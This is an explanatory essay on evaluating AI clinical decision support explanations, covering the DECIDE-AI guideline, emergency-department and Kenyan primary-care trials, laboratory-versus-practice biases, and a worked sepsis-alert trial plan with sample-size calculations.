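A hospital that is new to a product usually starts with a small live evaluation. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report about this stage. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, has 27 items and was drawn up with 151 experts. It emphasises safety and human factors, such as how the product fits into clinicians' work. A comparison group is optional, because these studies are usually too small to show whether a product is effective.

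DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability. Some of the experts argued that an output can be clinically valuable whether or not anyone can interpret it, and there was no generally accepted way to measure interpretability. Researchers can therefore follow the guideline without reporting whether anyone read the explanation. An early evaluation is still a good time to find out whether the list of factors fits on the ward's monitors. Vasey and colleagues accept that developers may change the product during this stage if they do so safely and report it, so developers could shorten a list that doesn't fit and test it again.

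One such evaluation measured what happened as doctors' shifts went on. Researchers tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. Nature Medicine published the evaluation in 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarised the results. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had SHAKED. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

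Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift multiplied the odds that a doctor would open it by 0.72 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). For a doctor who used it for 60% of patients in the first hour, that would mean:

| Hours later | Odds of use | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 10% |

Yesil attributes the fall within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also have had more patients, or been finishing cases they had already decided. The fall over four weeks could have another cause, such as fading novelty. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors may have saved it for decisions where it seemed worth the time.

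These figures measure use of the tool, not of its explanations. A doctor who opened SHAKED may have read only its suggestion. Doctors who didn't open it almost certainly saw none of its explanations, so the fall in use limits how many explanations could have been seen. It doesn't show whether tired doctors who still opened the tool read less of what it displayed. An automatic alert might reach more tired doctors, but they could ignore it just as easily.

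### Randomising whether the explanation appears

To measure the explanation's effect in live care, researchers can have the software show the model's advice for every patient and randomly include or omit the explanation. No published trial appears to have done this with a deployed sepsis or deterioration model, although it requires only a small change to the software.

Researchers can randomise by alert, by patient or by doctor. If they randomise by alert, a nurse might see the explanation for a patient while the doctor does not. Randomising by patient gives everyone treating that patient the same version, but doctors can apply what they learn from the explanations to patients whose alerts have none. Randomising by doctor reduces this problem, but doctors who share a patient may then see different versions and compare them.

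A study will underestimate an explanation's effect if doctors hear the same reasons from colleagues in cases where the explanation was meant to be withheld. Suppose the explanation changes decisions in 5% of cases, and doctors hear the reasons in a fifth of the cases meant to be without it. If hearing the reasons works as well as reading them, the measured difference falls from 5 percentage points to 4.

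A hospital group with a busy alert could run a large trial quickly. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, such as antibiotics within an hour of the alert, the approximate number of alerts in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of alerts followed by the outcome and d is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.04, they need 2,500 alerts in each group, or 5,000 altogether. The five TREWS hospitals averaged about 1,300 alerts a month, so they could have collected that many in about four months. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 15 months. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same doctor resemble each other.

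A change in antibiotic orders is an improvement only if the right patients get antibiotics. TREWS users confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but they had already seen the alert, so their judgement isn't an independent check on it. Reviewers should decide later whether each patient had sepsis, using culture results and the course of the illness, without knowing what the software advised or whether it gave reasons.

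If the software randomises whether the explanation appears at all hours, researchers can fairly compare patients with and without it on busy shifts, and separately on quiet ones. Researchers can't randomise how busy a real emergency department is, so if the explanation helps less on busy shifts, the cause could be lack of time or differences in the patients or staff. A hospital deciding whether to show the explanation at its busiest times can use the busy-shift result without knowing the cause.

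### Cluster trials and the Kenyan clinics

A cluster trial randomises groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or ward. Each group gets only one version, but the trial provides less information per patient because patients in the same group tend to have similar results. In a stepped-wedge trial, all wards start without the explanation and switch to it one after another in random order. Managers often prefer this design because every ward eventually gets the explanation.

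In a stepped-wedge trial, the periods with explanations come later, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. If doctors lost interest in the alert month by month, as they did with SHAKED, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the explanation look responsible for the decline. Researchers need to compare wards that have switched with wards that haven't in the same month. Every ward must also have the advice from the beginning, or the trial will measure the effect of introducing the whole alert rather than the effect of adding the explanation.

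*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a cluster trial run in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who often work without a senior colleague to consult. Fifty-two had help from AI Consult, which used the language model GPT-4o to check what they entered in the patient's record. The others used the same record system without AI Consult.

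They planned for about 90 patients per officer and assumed that similarities between one officer's patients would increase the number of patients needed by half, so 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones. If they had randomised the 16 clinics instead, and patients within a clinic were as similar as one officer's patients, 9,000 patients would have provided only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

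AI Consult ran automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with written guidance. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool in the same clinics, describes green as needing no action, yellow as advisory and red as requiring review. The developers chose this format to limit the mental effort of using the tool. In both studies, the officers were free to ignore the tool.

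The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

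Six family doctors also reviewed 2,000 consultations. They were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI Consult (odds ratios 1.74 and 1.71). Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect the model's wording rather than better decisions.

The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings in the trial, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

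The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if they objected to every rejection of the advice, at least 484 of those responses followed it fully or in part. Nearly all the advice was sound, so the reviewers probably objected mostly to what officers left out. Counting partial adherence as success would make the response to red alerts look much better than the reviewers thought it was.

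These results don't isolate the effect of an explanation, because officers without AI Consult saw no signal, advice or reasons. An officer who had it might have seen a red signal, rechecked the record and found the mistake without reading the guidance. The software was also switched off for the comparison group, so it generated no hidden red alerts that could be used to measure how often officers corrected such problems unprompted. A third group could have received only the signal and the recommended action, to test whether the reasons made a difference.

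The trial also provides little evidence about urgent decisions. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral, and they didn't vary or analyse the time available for each decision.

Some officers may have shared what they learned from the tool, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Officers from both groups saw the same patient in only 306 consultations, about 3% of the total, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Researchers testing an explanation would need to record such events just as carefully, because its effect is probably smaller.

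### Consent, safety and staff privacy

Withholding an explanation is acceptable when nobody knows whether it helps and clinicians can still see the advice and the full patient record. Evidence from written cases leaves the benefit uncertain, since explanations have sometimes made people follow wrong advice more often. Clinicians in both groups should still see any information they need for safety. For example, if the model used a lactate result from nine hours ago, both groups should see a warning about the result's age, even if that warning is normally part of the explanation.

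Researchers should also check whether the explanation affects the software's legal status. In the United States, a product might lose its exemption from device regulation if the study hides the basis of its recommendations for half the patients. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

Both clinicians and patients are participants in these trials. Vasey and colleagues include clinicians because researchers collect data about them as users, so they might logically be asked to consent. In the Kenyan trial, both officers and patients gave written consent, and patients knew that their clinician might use an AI tool but not which group they were in. Shift changes can easily disrupt this kind of trial. In Kenya, officers who had not consented carried out 570 consultations, which the researchers recorded as protocol deviations.

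A drowsy patient in an emergency department can't give informed consent, and a doctor responding to an alert has no time to ask for it. An ethics committee may waive individual consent if it judges that the added risk is very small and the trial could not otherwise take place, though rules differ between countries. Hospitals can still put up notices and afterwards let patients refuse the use of their data.

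Clinicians should know that the display will vary, but describing the hypothesis in detail might make them study every explanation. Researchers can tell them that the trial compares versions of the alert, then describe its full purpose when the trial ends. The ethics committee should approve the wording.

An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial. The Kenyan board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. That trial had no formal rules for stopping early because of a benefit. A trial of explanations should set limits for harm in advance, such as a delay in antibiotics for patients with confirmed sepsis or a rise in missed infections. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so early checks should require stronger evidence of harm. The board also needs to look at both groups, since either showing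 or withholding the explanation could cause harm.

The logs could contain details that a manager or lawyer might want to use against a named doctor, such as six ignored alerts in the eleventh hour of a night shift. Researchers should replace names with codes, keep the list linking codes to names away from managers, and report results only for groups large enough to hide individuals. Before the trial, they should agree with the hospital that nobody will use the data for discipline, and tell staff about any legal limits to that promise.

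Privacy also affects data quality. Doctors who think managers are counting their clicks can open every explanation for a second and then close it, and the log would show high use even though nobody was reading the explanations.

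## Why laboratory results may not hold in practice

Nearly all the evidence on how explanations affect decisions comes from volunteers working on written cases, images or simulated patients. These settings differ from a ward in many ways, but some of the differences don't bias the result. An explanation's effect is the difference between a group given advice alone and a group given advice plus an explanation, so laboratory conditions distort it only when they change one group more than the other. For example, if taking part in an experiment makes every doctor more careful and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in both groups, both scores will be too high for an ordinary shift, but the difference between them will be correct.

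### What researchers usually measure

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working healthcare model. Participants had medical training in 75 of them, and 56 included people with substantial practical experience. The average study had 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

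| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the model or the explanation | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Mental effort | 20 |
| Speed | 12 |
| Whether people changed their answer or agreed with the model | 10 |
| Willingness to hand control to the model | 2 |

The review calls the last of these reliance, so more than two studies may have observed whether people followed advice. Its measure of performance covers the prediction and the explanation together, so many of those 23 studies may provide little evidence about the explanation alone.

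The review counts studies by medical field, including 11 in emergency medicine, but not by whether they took place in laboratory or live settings. It notes that most studies tested a prototype at a single point in time. Clinicians in such studies have no chance to get used to the explanations or grow tired of them.

### Forced exposure

In an experiment, the explanation is usually on the screen with little competing for attention, and some researchers ask about it after every case. On a ward, many clinicians may never open it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 6 percentage points when a clinician reads it. Everyone reads it in the laboratory, but only 40% of clinicians read it in practice:

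average effect in practice = effect when read × share who read it = 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points

The effect measured in the laboratory, where clinicians are made to see the explanation, is two and a half times as large as the effect on the ward. A trial would need about six times as many decisions to detect the smaller effect. Forced exposure exaggerates the harm from a bad explanation in the same way.

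The 40% is invented, and the calculation makes two assumptions. One is that the explanation has no effect on clinicians who don't read it. If the presence of an explanation made them trust wrong advice more, and this lowered their accuracy by 1 point, the average effect would fall to 1.8 points.

The other assumption is that the clinicians who read it in practice would benefit as much as the average person in the laboratory. Suppose instead that the explanation adds 12 points for the least experienced 40% of clinicians and 2 points for everyone else, which still averages 6. The effect in practice then depends on who reads it:

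| Who reads the explanation | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone, as in the laboratory | 6 points |
| A random 40% | 2.4 points |
| The least experienced 40% | 4.8 points |
| 40%, all of them more experienced | 0.8 points |

Researchers can measure the effect of forced exposure to explanations by keeping the explanation always visible for half the participants and giving the other half a button to open it, as they would have at work, with other tasks waiting. They can then check a hospital's logs to see how often clinicians press the real button.

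Instructions can also force clinicians to pay attention. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through written cases with a language model. Those who used it as they liked tended to scan the answer for one confirming detail and move on. Clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers had them write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. The researchers didn't randomise the two approaches, and they studied advice more than explanations. But instructions could easily affect how people read a list of factors in the same way.

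### Being observed, with no patient at risk

Doctors who know that researchers are watching may read an explanation they would otherwise skip, which would exaggerate the explanation's effect. Changes in behavior caused by being observed are known as the Hawthorne effect, and evidence on their size is limited. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it. According to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines*, any effect is short-lived and probably makes staff follow protocols more closely.

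Being observed can change people's behaviour without invalidating a comparison between groups. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* describes a French trial, with 10,597 patients, of waiting-room posters and leaflets about flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3% in both groups while it fell by 2.4% across the district. Taking part in the trial may have caused the rise, but the comparison still showed no detectable benefit from the posters and leaflets.

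Researchers can look for an effect of observation by comparing behaviour early and late in a session. *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* made a similar comparison in critical care, on the theory that staff would avoid chatting when an observer first arrived. The share of time staff spent on social activities in the first ten minutes did not differ significantly from the share over the whole observation. Researchers could likewise compare how often doctors open explanations at the start and end of an observed shift. They should also check the logs for shifts with no observer, in case being watched changes doctors' behaviour for the whole shift.

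The effect of removing real consequences is harder to judge. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34.0%, compared with 10% in Australian practice at a first screening. They may have recalled more because no real woman would have to come back, though they may also have expected more cancers in a test. An explanation that encourages treatment could have a larger effect in a laboratory than in practice, because unnecessary antibiotics harm nobody there. The effect could be smaller than in practice if the explanation encourages doctors to recheck the patient, since they have less reason to do so. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they will have to defend their decisions to a senior colleague, and see whether the explanation's effect changes.

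### Missing context and interruptions

A written case leaves out how the patient looks, what the family said and what the doctor remembers from last week. This can distort the explanation's effect in either direction. A list of factors adds more when the doctor has little other information, so a sparse case may exaggerate the list's value. But doctors often need context to recognise that advice is wrong. If the written version of the sepsis case omitted the convulsion, no doctor could use the list to question the alert. Researchers can test this by giving some participants a short summary and others the full record, each with and without the explanation.

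Experiments also tend to give clinicians one job at a time. *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time* acknowledges that its radiologists only had to look for aneurysms, unlike in their daily work. In practice, alerts can interrupt urgent care. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of a weight-loss alert during a cardiac resuscitation, and reports that clinicians accept most alerts less than 10% of the time. Interruptions leave less time and attention for the explanation, so an experiment without them probably overstates the explanation's effect. Researchers can add scripted interruptions to a random half of the cases. In live care, they can count from the log the other alerts and messages each doctor received in the minute before and the minute after the explanation appeared.

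### Artificial error rates

Experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. But the same review describes an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays in which only 12% of alerts were correct. The advice clinicians get in a hospital can therefore be much more or much less accurate than the advice in an experiment.

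A difference between the model's error rate in the laboratory and in practice matters most when an explanation makes clinicians follow all advice more often. For example, a hypothetical explanation that raised clinicians' accuracy by 4 points when 75% of the advice was correct would lower it by about 6 points if only 12% were correct. The actual drop might be smaller, because clinicians who see mostly false alarms learn to distrust them. Researchers can find the true error rate by running the model in practice without showing clinicians its output. They can test how clinicians adapt by randomly assigning them to sets of cases with different error rates.

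### Rare true positives

Disease is also much rarer in practice than in most experiments, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer still made up only about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

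| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that varied how often a target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

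Clinicians sometimes do better in practice than in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better overall, and differed less from one another, when they first read mammograms in the clinic than when they reread them in an experiment. The two mammography studies may be compatible, because radiologists who recall women more readily in a laboratory will find more cancers but also raise more false alarms, and overall performance depends on both.

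A laboratory study could underestimate the benefit of an explanation that points out disease the doctor would otherwise overlook. In the study by Evans and colleagues, such an explanation could have prevented at most 12 misses per 100 cancers in the laboratory, but up to 30 in the clinic. The explanation could also help less than expected in the clinic if doctors who rarely see a true alert stop reading the reasons.

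Inserting test cases with and without explanations into routine work would measure this directly. Evans and colleagues could insert test cases because radiologists were reading the images in batches, hours or days after the scan, and the researchers could block the false reports. A hospital can't add an imaginary patient with sepsis to its emergency department in the same way, so it would have to randomise whether real alerts include an explanation and wait for enough true cases.

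### Novelty, repeated use and fatigue

People may read a new display out of curiosity, which would inflate its early effect. They may also need practice with it, so a single session could underestimate what experienced users would gain. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes an evaluation with 16 medical professionals, who found that a tool with SHAP charts took some learning. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers can randomise whether clinicians see the explanation over several months and calculate its effect for each month.

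Clinicians become less responsive to alerts as they see more of them. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* evaluated alerts that encouraged clinicians to stop unnecessary medicines. The estimated probability that a clinician acted on an alert was 0.69%, and each further alert in the same encounter roughly halved the odds. An experiment with only a few alerts would miss this and probably overestimate the explanation's effect. Researchers should record how many alerts each clinician has already seen, and compare the explanation's effect at low and high counts.

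Long use can also change what clinicians do without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, and the AI gave prompts without explaining them. If explanations kept clinicians thinking about each case, they might slow such a loss of skill, but only a study lasting months could detect that effect.

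Laboratory effects are probably also too large because many volunteers take part when they are rested. Doctors used the SHAKED system less as their shifts went on, for example. To measure the effect of fatigue, researchers can randomly schedule some participants before a shift and others after one. They can also look for changes within a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) did this for six radiology experiments of 27 to 100 cases each. Researchers could do the same with little effort for any experiment that recorded the order and time of its answers.

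### Volunteers

Clinicians who volunteer to test explanations are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues and more willing to read what it displays. The measured effect would then be larger than the effect in practice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 of its 31 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Clinicians may really like explanations that much, but those who dislike such tools may also have declined to take part.

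Researchers should compare volunteers with the whole department on experience, role and past use of decision support. If the explanation helps junior doctors more and most volunteers are junior, researchers can reweight the results to match the department. Reweighting can't correct for differences in enthusiasm, which staff records don't include, so a live trial that includes everyone on the rota is the better test.

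### What clinicians say about explanations in a hurry

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviewees thought explanations mattered most while clinicians were deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less once they knew it well. Half asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional.

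None of the 14 Australian interviewees had used AI-driven decision support, so their view of what happens with familiarity is a prediction. It agrees with what users of the TREWS sepsis alert told Henry and colleagues after working with it. The interviewees also saw two different lists of factors for the same correct prediction, and the difference didn't trouble them much as long as the prediction was accurate. If clinicians are content with either list, the particular reasons may influence them less than they expect.

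Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians about computer interpretation of electrocardiograms (ECGs) for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025). Clinicians said emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less". Most didn't mind not understanding an algorithm as long as it was accurate.

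The researchers had defined explainability as fully understanding every step an algorithm takes to produce its output, and few doctors would want that in an emergency. The same clinicians liked coloured highlights that showed which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered. Their answers are therefore much stronger evidence against long technical explanations than against a short list or a highlight. Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, and likewise found that the clinicians wanted guidance on how to act more than technical detail.

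These are views that clinicians stated rather than behaviour that was observed. Several of the UK clinicians said they had learned to ignore the computer's reading of an ECG, yet one described being "terrified" when it indicated a heart attack that the doctor couldn't see on the trace.

### What only a laboratory can do

A laboratory is the only place where researchers can safely give 200 doctors the same wrong advice about the same patient and vary nothing but the explanation. In a hospital, researchers can randomise whether an explanation appears, but they have to wait for errors to happen, and each error involves a different patient.

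Forced exposure has an advantage when the result is null, because an explanation that made no difference when everybody read it is unlikely to help on a ward where fewer people do. Suppose the 95% interval for its effect runs from −1 to 2 percentage points. If 40% of clinicians read the explanation in practice, and the two assumptions behind the earlier calculation hold, the benefit is unlikely to exceed 0.8 points.

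This argument works only if the study could have detected a useful effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4. Scores were 2 points higher with GPT-4, but the interval ran from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A study of explanations with an interval that wide would provide little evidence about whether they help.

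The explanation also has to be sound, unlike the chart of random values that Laxar and colleagues used. Even a sound explanation might fail in a first session because clinicians have not yet learned to read it.

### Which findings should transfer

A laboratory finding is more likely to hold on a ward if its cause is also present there. For example, doctors who can't finish reading an explanation in a quiet room won't finish one between interruptions. The size of a benefit is much less likely to be the same on a ward, because it depends on how many clinicians read the explanation, who they are and how often the advice is wrong.

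| Laboratory finding | Likely to transfer? | What to test in live care |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation takes longer to read than the time available | Yes | Whether clinicians return to it later |
| Clinicians miss a model's error even with the explanation and plenty of time | Probably | Whether experience with the model helps them |
| Written reasons make wrong advice more convincing | Probably, for clinicians who read them | How many read them, and how often the advice is wrong |
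| The explanation raises accuracy by a given number of points | The direction perhaps, the size no | The effect with a randomised display |
| The explanation appears before the decision | Only if the alert has the same timing, since many clinicians in the trauma experiment answered before the advice appeared | The times of alerts and orders |
| Clinicians rate the explanation as useful | The rating perhaps, but ratings did not match gaze even in simulation | Whether they open it and decide differently |
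| Clinicians read the explanation throughout a session | No | Opening rates over several months |

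## A worked study plan for an emergency department alert

Suppose a group of 12 emergency departments with 300 doctors already uses a sepsis alert that shows the patient's risk and advises starting antibiotics. Managers want to know whether adding a "Why?" button that opens a list of contributing factors would improve busy doctors' first response. The plan below has three stages. Its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

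| Stage | Question | Primary outcome | Condition for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timed cases | Does the list improve decisions when doctors must read it quickly? | Correct first responses under a deadline, with and without the list | The 95% interval for the improvement is above zero, and doctors follow wrong advice no more often with the list |
| 2. Simulation | Does the list reach doctors before they respond? | Share of simulations in which the doctor reads or hears the list before responding | At least 24 of 40 simulations |
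| 3. Live trial | Does offering the list improve responses on ordinary shifts? | Correct first responses within an hour of the alert | Keep the list if responses improve by a worthwhile amount and selectivity does not fall |

### Deciding which responses are correct

A doctor can respond to the alert by ordering antibiotics, checking something first (such as repeating the lactate), or not treating for sepsis. Expert reviewers decide which of these responses were acceptable, using only what was known when the alert appeared. They don't see the advice, the list or what the doctor did. The advice counts as wrong if ordering antibiotics at once was not acceptable.

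Researchers should record correctness and reliance separately, because more than one response can be acceptable. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, experts gave their top score to between one and four treatments per patient. If the alert recommends antibiotics but a quick check is also acceptable, a doctor who checks first has responded correctly without following the advice.

Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) asked intensive care doctors to classify the same five written cases and found that their answers varied widely. Three reviewers who did not treat the patient should therefore judge each case independently and then discuss disagreements. Reviewers should be able to mark a case as uncertain, and researchers should report the results with and without those cases.

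In the live trial, the reviewers then read the rest of the record and decide whether the patient had sepsis. *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making* describes a process for deciding separately whether the patient had an infection, whether organs were failing, and whether the response to the infection caused the failure. Separating these questions helps with patients like the man with the convulsion, whose abnormal readings may have another cause. The final diagnosis is a secondary outcome because giving antibiotics to a patient who turns out to have no infection can be a reasonable first response.

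Reviewers will misjudge some responses. If they misjudge 10% at random in both groups, a true improvement of 6 percentage points will appear as 6 × (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 4.8 points. Detecting this smaller difference takes more than 1.5 times as many alerts.

Compliance with a treatment checklist would be easier to measure, but it can improve without better care. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, randomised 66 emergency doctors to receive either prompt feedback on their sepsis care or the usual delayed feedback. Compliance was 82.9% with prompt feedback and 70.1% with delayed feedback, but they caution that better documentation may explain some of the difference. A checklist for patients with sepsis also doesn't measure whether doctors avoid giving antibiotics to uninfected patients.

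### Stage one: timed cases

Researchers recruit 252 doctors from other hospitals, so that nobody in the live trial has practised with the list. They randomly assign 63 to each of the four combinations of list or no list and deadline or no deadline, and use a pilot to set the deadline. Every doctor responds to the same 20 cases and sees the same advice, which is wrong in eight of them. This matches the live error rate of about 40% found in this example by running the model silently.

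The main comparison is between the two groups with a deadline. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point improvement requires

doctors per group = 2 × 7.85 × 12² / 6² ≈ 63

The live calculation below shows how the 7.85 comes from the chosen error rate and power. With 63 doctors per group, the 95% interval for how much the deadline changes the list's effect extends about 6 points either way. That interval is too wide to settle the question, but it can guide the next step.

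If the list helps only without a deadline, the researchers should shorten it and repeat the experiment. If it doesn't help in either condition, they should try another kind of explanation. If it raises accuracy but makes doctors follow wrong advice more often, they should redesign it, because it could do harm wherever the alert is less reliable.

### Stage two: the order of events

The list can't help if it arrives after the decision. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* reports that the alert came after the first antibiotic order for 22% of 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. Advice that arrives before the order may still have little influence if the doctor already has a plan. In MARS-ED, a Dutch trial, doctors saw a risk score after making an initial assessment and preliminary plan. According to ReachMD, the score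 changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients.

Staff may also never open the list of reasons. In *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025), a hospital alert offered nurses short lessons on sepsis. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lessons had only 30 views. A list of reasons is more relevant to the patient than a lesson, but hospitals shouldn't assume that staff will open it.

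In stage two, 60 doctors each work with a nurse to treat the man with the convulsion in a simulation. Forty of the doctors have the "Why?" button and 20 don't. Video and software logs record when the alert appears, who opens the list, whether anyone reads it aloud, and when the doctor first responds. Comparing the two groups provides a rough check on whether the list delays treatment.

If 24 of the 40 doctors see the list in time, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from roughly 45% to 75%. The whole interval is above the 40% opening rate assumed in planning the live trial, which leaves some room for doctors to be less attentive on a real shift. If fewer doctors see the list in time, the researchers should change when or where it appears and repeat the simulation.

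### Stage three: the live trial

Every doctor still gets the alert with the same risk and advice. For a random half of patients, the alert also has the "Why?" button. The trial includes each patient's first alert if nobody has already ordered antibiotics. The 12 departments have about 2,000 such alerts a month.

Hospitals have run similar tests with other alerts. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes using a hospital's record system to run rapid randomised trials of alert designs. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes one such trial in the same New York health system, in which the software randomised patients to an existing or a revised flu vaccination alert. A much larger trial randomises emergency patients in New York to sepsis alerts for nurses, prescribing clinicians, both or neither. PlainTrial lists its target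 as 25,668 participants. The trial tests the alerts but not explanations of them.

Doctors might take a missing button to mean that the model had found no particular reason for concern. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* did not randomise patients, partly because of a similar risk that a doctor might take a missing alert to mean that the patient didn't have the problem. Alerts without the button should therefore say "Reasons hidden for study".

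### How many alerts the trial needs

Suppose doctors respond correctly to 70% of alerts without the list and would respond correctly to 76% if they all read it. The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct responses. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided error rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Then

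n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855

This assumes that each decision is independent. If the researchers randomise doctors instead of alerts, they need more alerts, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. The multiplier is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of alerts per doctor and ICC is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how alike one doctor's decisions are. With 20 alerts each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial then needs 855 × 1.95 ≈ 1,670 alerts per arm, from 84 doctors.

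The right ICC is hard to know in advance. Boussina and colleagues found 0.018 among their emergency doctors, while Sivaraman and colleagues planned their written-case experiment for values from 0.1 to 0.4. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching delivered by site or programme. With 20 alerts per doctor:

| ICC | Design effect | Alerts per arm | Doctors per arm |
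|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1.34 | 1,150 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,670 | 84 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 2,480 | 124 |

These figures assume that doctors always open the list. If they open it for only 40% of alerts, and it has no effect when unopened, the expected rise is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. The number of independent decisions becomes

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.724 × 0.276) / 0.024² ≈ 5,580 per arm

The 12 departments would produce enough alerts in less than six months if the researchers randomised by alert. Randomising by doctor, with 20 alerts each and an ICC of 0.05, would require about 10,900 alerts and 544 doctors per arm, but only 300 doctors are available in total.

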